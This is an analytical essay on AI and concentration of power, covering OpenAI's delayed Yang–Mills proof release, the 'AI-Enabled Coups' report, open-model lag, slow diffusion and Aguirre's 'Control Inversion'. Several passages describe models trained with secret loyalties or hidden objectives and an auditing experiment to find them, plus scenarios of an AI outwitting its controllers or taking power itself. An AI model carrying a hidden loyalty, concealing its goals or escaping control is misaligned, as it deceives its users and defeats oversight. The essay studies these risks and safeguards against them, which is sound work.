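### A proof left with five physicists

Developers can restrict access to a result as well as to a model. On 26 October OpenAI announced three new mathematical results. It released the AI's work on two of them, a conjecture in geometry and a hypothesis about how fast algorithms can be. It withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, and gave it to a "shepherding committee" of five physicists. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before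 releasing it.

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe the three fundamental forces other than gravity. It predicts the behaviour of particles extremely well, but mathematicians had never constructed it rigorously, without approximations. Doing so is the first part of one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems. The second part, about the masses of the particles the theory predicts, is still open.

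*Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a blog post by Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, quotes OpenAI's announcement of the Yang–Mills proof. The models had produced the proof on 9 September, nearly seven weeks before the public heard of it. OpenAI said that because the work was so long and complex, it had waited for a Lean version, which it finished on 16 October. Woit reports that a group of mathematicians who advise OpenAI on releasing results called for it to publish the details immediately.

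On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists had checked whether the Lean code, about a million lines long, matched the problem. They published the code but held back the written proof, which they said they "do not claim to fully understand".

Once the code was public, people could dispute what it proved. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), Woit argues that the official description of the prize problem rules out a weak kind of existence proof unless its author also establishes further properties of the theory. He says OpenAI's proof is of this weak kind and doesn't establish those properties. The committee was well qualified to judge this, since one of its members, Arthur Jaffe, wrote the description with Edward Witten. But the dispute is about whether a formal statement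 matches the problem people care about. Lean can't check that, so it matters that more than five people can examine the statement.

Woit adds that within hours of the code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations of the proof. After more criticism, the committee released the 1,147 pages too, about a month after the announcement. It defended the delay, according to Woit's post on the release, *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026). Outsiders could only then examine OpenAI's claim to have constructed "a unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particles. Woit, a harsh critic of the whole project, says the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs.

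The safety reasons for restricting Mythos Preview don't apply here, because a proof about Yang–Mills theory can't be used to attack a hospital. Checking a proof before releasing it can prevent embarrassment, but OpenAI had already announced the result. For two weeks, nobody outside a group it had chosen could contradict its description of the proof. Although the stakes were low and the secrecy didn't last, the case is a clear example of privileged access without full comprehension, because the five people with access did not claim to understand the proof fully.

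### Power without other people's help

The most serious version of the argument is about seizing control of a state. Rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and engineers, who can refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet officials who commanded the army and the security service tried to take power in Moscow. Members of an elite unit balked at storming the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

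Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check, because a leader could replace the people whose cooperation he needs with systems that obey him. A simple calculation shows how much protection may be lost. If a plot needs *n* people and each has an independent probability *r* of refusing or reporting it, the chance that nobody does is

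(1 − *r*)ⁿ

With *r* = 10%, a plot that needs 50 people has about a 0.5% chance of succeeding. If AI systems do most of the work and only three people have to know, the chance is 73%. The first figure is probably too low because people don't decide independently, and a soldier who sees others obey may obey too. Even so, a plot is more likely to succeed when it needs fewer people.

The report describes three ways this could happen. The most overt is *singular loyalty*, in which a head of state insists that military and government AI systems follow his personal orders, then gradually replaces staff who might object. He could justify the replacements as efficiency measures, and each one might actually save money.

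*Secret loyalties* would be much harder to detect. Someone at an AI developer could train a model to serve him while it appears to serve its users. An army might then test the model, find that it works well, and install it in drones and command systems. If the model also helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to systems he never worked on.

In the third case, a few people have *exclusive access* to capabilities that are useful for taking power, such as planning strategy, breaking into computers, persuading people and designing weapons. A company's leaders could run millions of copies of a secret internal model at once to outmanoeuvre a government that has only the public version. They could also combine these routes, for example by using their exclusive access to plant secret loyalties in systems they sell.

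O'Sullivan recounts an episode from 2023 that shows how much leaders still depended on their staff. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been candid with it. The board had the right to do so, but employees threatened to leave en masse, and Microsoft, the company's main funder, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. He was back within days. The employees used their power to protect their leader, but they could equally have used it against him. If AI systems did most of their work, a threat to leave would have much less effect in either case.

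Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards for each route. They say developers should train models to refuse to help anyone with a coup, including heads of state and the developers' own executives. Developers should also protect models against tampering, let outsiders audit them for secret loyalties and make sure that no individual can use the most powerful versions without safeguards or records. They should share capabilities with several independent institutions and disclose what their systems can do. Governments should require all this, buy military AI from more than one supplier and make the systems follow the law rather than a particular person.

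Any company can require two people to approve an unusual use of an internal model. Finding a secret loyalty is much harder, though there is some encouraging evidence. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could study the model's internal numbers and its training data, and they succeeded. The fourth could only converse with the model, as an ordinary customer would, and failed. A government that buys a system without inside access would be in the fourth team's position. The successful teams also knew there was something to look for, and the model's makers had not tried especially hard to hide it.

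A model trained to refuse to help with a coup has to recognise one. This is easy if a general orders it to arrest the parliament, but harder after a disputed election, when both sides may claim to be the lawful government. If the model refuses both, the state may stop working, and if it picks one, its developer's training has helped to decide who rules. The best rule may be for the model to keep routine services running and refuse to use force for either side, but someone still has to define which services are routine.

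The report describes scenarios, and nobody has yet seen a coup of this kind. The later steps in these scenarios require systems that can reliably do the work of officers, administrators and security forces, including physical work. The report is useful mainly because it points out that many people help protect against tyranny without being appointed to do so, such as the clerk who leaks a document. An organisation that automates the clerk's job may not notice that it has lost that protection.

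### Open models and rival companies

A small group can't monopolise AI for long if everyone else is close behind. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by only months. In October 2025, it had estimated an average gap of about three months. Clark describes a study in which models small enough to run on a personal computer correctly answered 88.7% of single-question queries. In 2023, the best open models could match closed ones on only about 23% of queries.

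Open models are a good answer to fears about everyday dependence. If the contractor raised its price or cut off the ministry, the ministry could run an open model on its own computers, and no company could withdraw it. Open models are a weaker answer for unusual projects that need many agents for days, because downloading a model doesn't provide the computers to run it. The study in Clark's newsletter also left out long tasks. Outsiders can measure how far open models lag only against the models they know about, so a stronger unreleased model would make the true gap larger.

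How much a few months matter depends on how fast the leading models improve. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every *d* months and the followers are *L* months behind, the leader can handle tasks longer by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*)

With a lag of four months and a doubling time of four months, the factor is 2. If AI systems sped up AI research enough to cut the doubling time to one month, the same lag would mean a factor of 16. Davidson and colleagues worry about this kind of acceleration. Without it, a lag of a few months probably gives too little time and too small an advantage for anyone to take over a country, but it is plenty of time to break into many computers.

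Even without open models, the leading companies compete with one another. While OpenAI's committee was keeping the Yang–Mills proof to itself, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Ethan Sussman were publicly posting their own work on the problem. Woit says they claimed a proof too, although it consisted of tens of thousands of unchecked pages. A company that hides a discovery risks losing the credit for it. Rivals also employ people who can recognise an exaggerated claim, and customers who distrust one supplier can go to another.

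However, competitors can't see inside one another's laboratories, so they would notice a false advertisement much sooner than a secret loyalty. They may also share an interest in avoiding inspection. As in the experiment on credence goods, competition may do little more than lower the price. A minister who can't evaluate her suppliers gains bargaining power by having three instead of one, but she doesn't understand them any better. Rivalry could be a better check if evaluators worked inside all three companies and could tell her which one was hiding something.

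Rivalry between states might be dangerous in itself. In Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre considers what happens when one side is about to build a system that would give it lasting superiority. To keep its lead, that side has to stop the others from catching up. The others can foresee this, which gives them reason to steal the system, sabotage it or go to war first. Rivals would then prevent one group from dominating, but the conflict could do more harm than the domination it prevented. Aguirre assumes that a decisive lead is possible and that governments would recognise it in time. A decisive lead looks doubtful if open models keep trailing by only a few months.

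### Why a powerful model may not confer much power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, doubt that a better model quickly changes who controls what. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products, and *diffusion*, the process by which a society adopts a technology. Diffusion happens only as fast as people and institutions change their habits, rules and organisation. Factories had electric power for nearly 40 years before it made them much more productive, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around it.

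Narayanan and Kapoor find similar delays with AI. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. People adopt AI even more slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Hospitals become more cautious after failures like this, and regulators require them to be careful. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep control of AI, and expect controlling it to become a growing part of their jobs.

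This argument is persuasive for most of the economy, though the figures from 2024 are old for such a fast-moving subject. Diffusion can also be fast when the obstacles are small, as it was at the software company that He and colleagues studied. A small group doesn't need the whole economy to adopt its system. A developer can use a new model as soon as it is ready, without first persuading hospitals to adopt it. The agent in the Medicare portal, for example, did not depend on adoption by anyone outside OpenAI.

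Slow institutions are a better defence against the coups described in the report by Davidson and colleagues, because armies test equipment for years and most officers would resist a machine that took orders from one man. War, or the fear of it, could weaken that defence because governments then cut testing short. The defence could also weaken over time, because an army that has adopted AI slowly and carefully over 20 years still ends up relying on it. People have to use those years to build safeguards.

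### Operators who do not understand the system either

Engineers who can't explain a system may not control it much better than the minister does. *Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025) goes further, arguing that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, it will stop giving power to its owners, as a tool does, and start absorbing it. On this view, the first organisation to build a superintelligent system would not control it for long, if at all.

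Aguirre defines meaningful human control as the ability to comprehend a system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three reasons why nobody could have such control over a superintelligent system. The system might work against its controllers and outwit them. Even if it shared their goals, it would think too fast and in too much depth for their instructions to mean much. Competition also pushes companies to delegate more and take less care.

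He illustrates the second reason with a chief executive who works at one-fiftieth of her company's speed. While she sleeps for eight hours, the company goes through 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Her staff mean well, but they can't wait ten weeks for each answer. She still signs things, but they learn to ask her only about what she can decide quickly, prepare the choices so that the sensible one is obvious, and handle the rest themselves. Clark finds this "quite persuasive", and it resembles what happens to the vaccine official, who receives one finished plan and a deadline. In his earlier essay, Aguirre similarly asks when a leader's role shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead".

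Aguirre concludes that nobody will end up in charge of AI systems far beyond human ability. If he is right, no small group will control those systems, but operators of weaker ones can have a good deal of control without full comprehension. The engineer in the vaccine case can't explain the planner's numbers, but she can still change a setting, see that her home district gets more vaccine and keep the change. Partial control is better suited to selfish use than to safe use, because a selfish operator only has to get the system to do roughly what she wants, while a responsible one also has to notice when it does something nobody wanted.

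Aguirre's first condition may also be too strict, since verification can sometimes replace comprehension. He allows that formally verified systems, developed with great care, might in theory be controllable, though few of the tasks people give to AI have the exact specification that formal verification requires.

One of these dangers can also lead to the other. A reader replying to *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argued that attempting such a coup would make it easy for the AI to take power itself. The plotters have to trust the system with weapons and secrets, and they can't bring in many people to supervise it without risking exposure. They would lose checks that might have revealed that the system was pursuing a different goal.

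Making AI systems controllable would not remove the political problem of who controls them. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the power it would confer, whether or not it escapes control. A perfectly obedient system would be very safe for whoever gives the orders, but everyone else's safety would depend on that person's character and the surrounding institutions.

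### Who should have access

Nielsen also stresses that such systems would make dangerous technologies easier to create, which is the main argument against giving everyone the strongest models. Suppose a million people can use a model to cause a disaster, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%. If only five organisations have the model and each has a 1% chance of abusing it, the chance that at least one does is about 5%, even though each organisation is ten thousand times as likely as an ordinary user to do harm.

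Narrow access looks much better on these invented figures, but the figures count only how often abuse happens. A criminal who shuts down a hospital's computers does terrible damage, but the hospital can recover. An organisation that uses AI to entrench itself may also gain control of the courts, regulators and news media that would have corrected the abuse. The calculation also assumes that nobody can defend against the million users. If many people have a model that is as good at repairing software as at attacking it, each attack should be less likely to succeed. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this kind of resilience to drastic restrictions, which they think would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

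Whether to restrict access to a small group probably depends on the capability. The ability to design a dangerous virus is a good candidate for restriction, because vaccines take months to make and distribute while an infection can spread in weeks. The case for restricting the ability to find software flaws is strong while defenders need a head start, and weakens as they fix the flaws. There is hardly any reason to restrict the ability to prove theorems, and a proof that nobody can misuse should be public as soon as its finder announces it.

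A developer can also share information about a capability widely while restricting access to it. Anthropic could not safely have given everyone Mythos Preview, but a developer in its position can tell a regulator which organisations have a restricted model, how it chose them and what they use it for. OpenAI could report how far ahead its internal models are without releasing them. Rivals could learn from such disclosures what is possible, and thieves could learn where to look, so developers would have to give some of the information to a public body instead of publishing it. Overseers would still gain inside knowledge they lack, without more people getting the means to do harm.

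The same approach would work for the vaccine planner. The ministry doesn't need every official to be able to change the system, and would be less safe if they could. It could require a second person to approve each change, and have someone outside the contractor run the old and new versions on the same data. That person could see that 4,000 doses had moved to one district, and ask the engineer why, without understanding either version.
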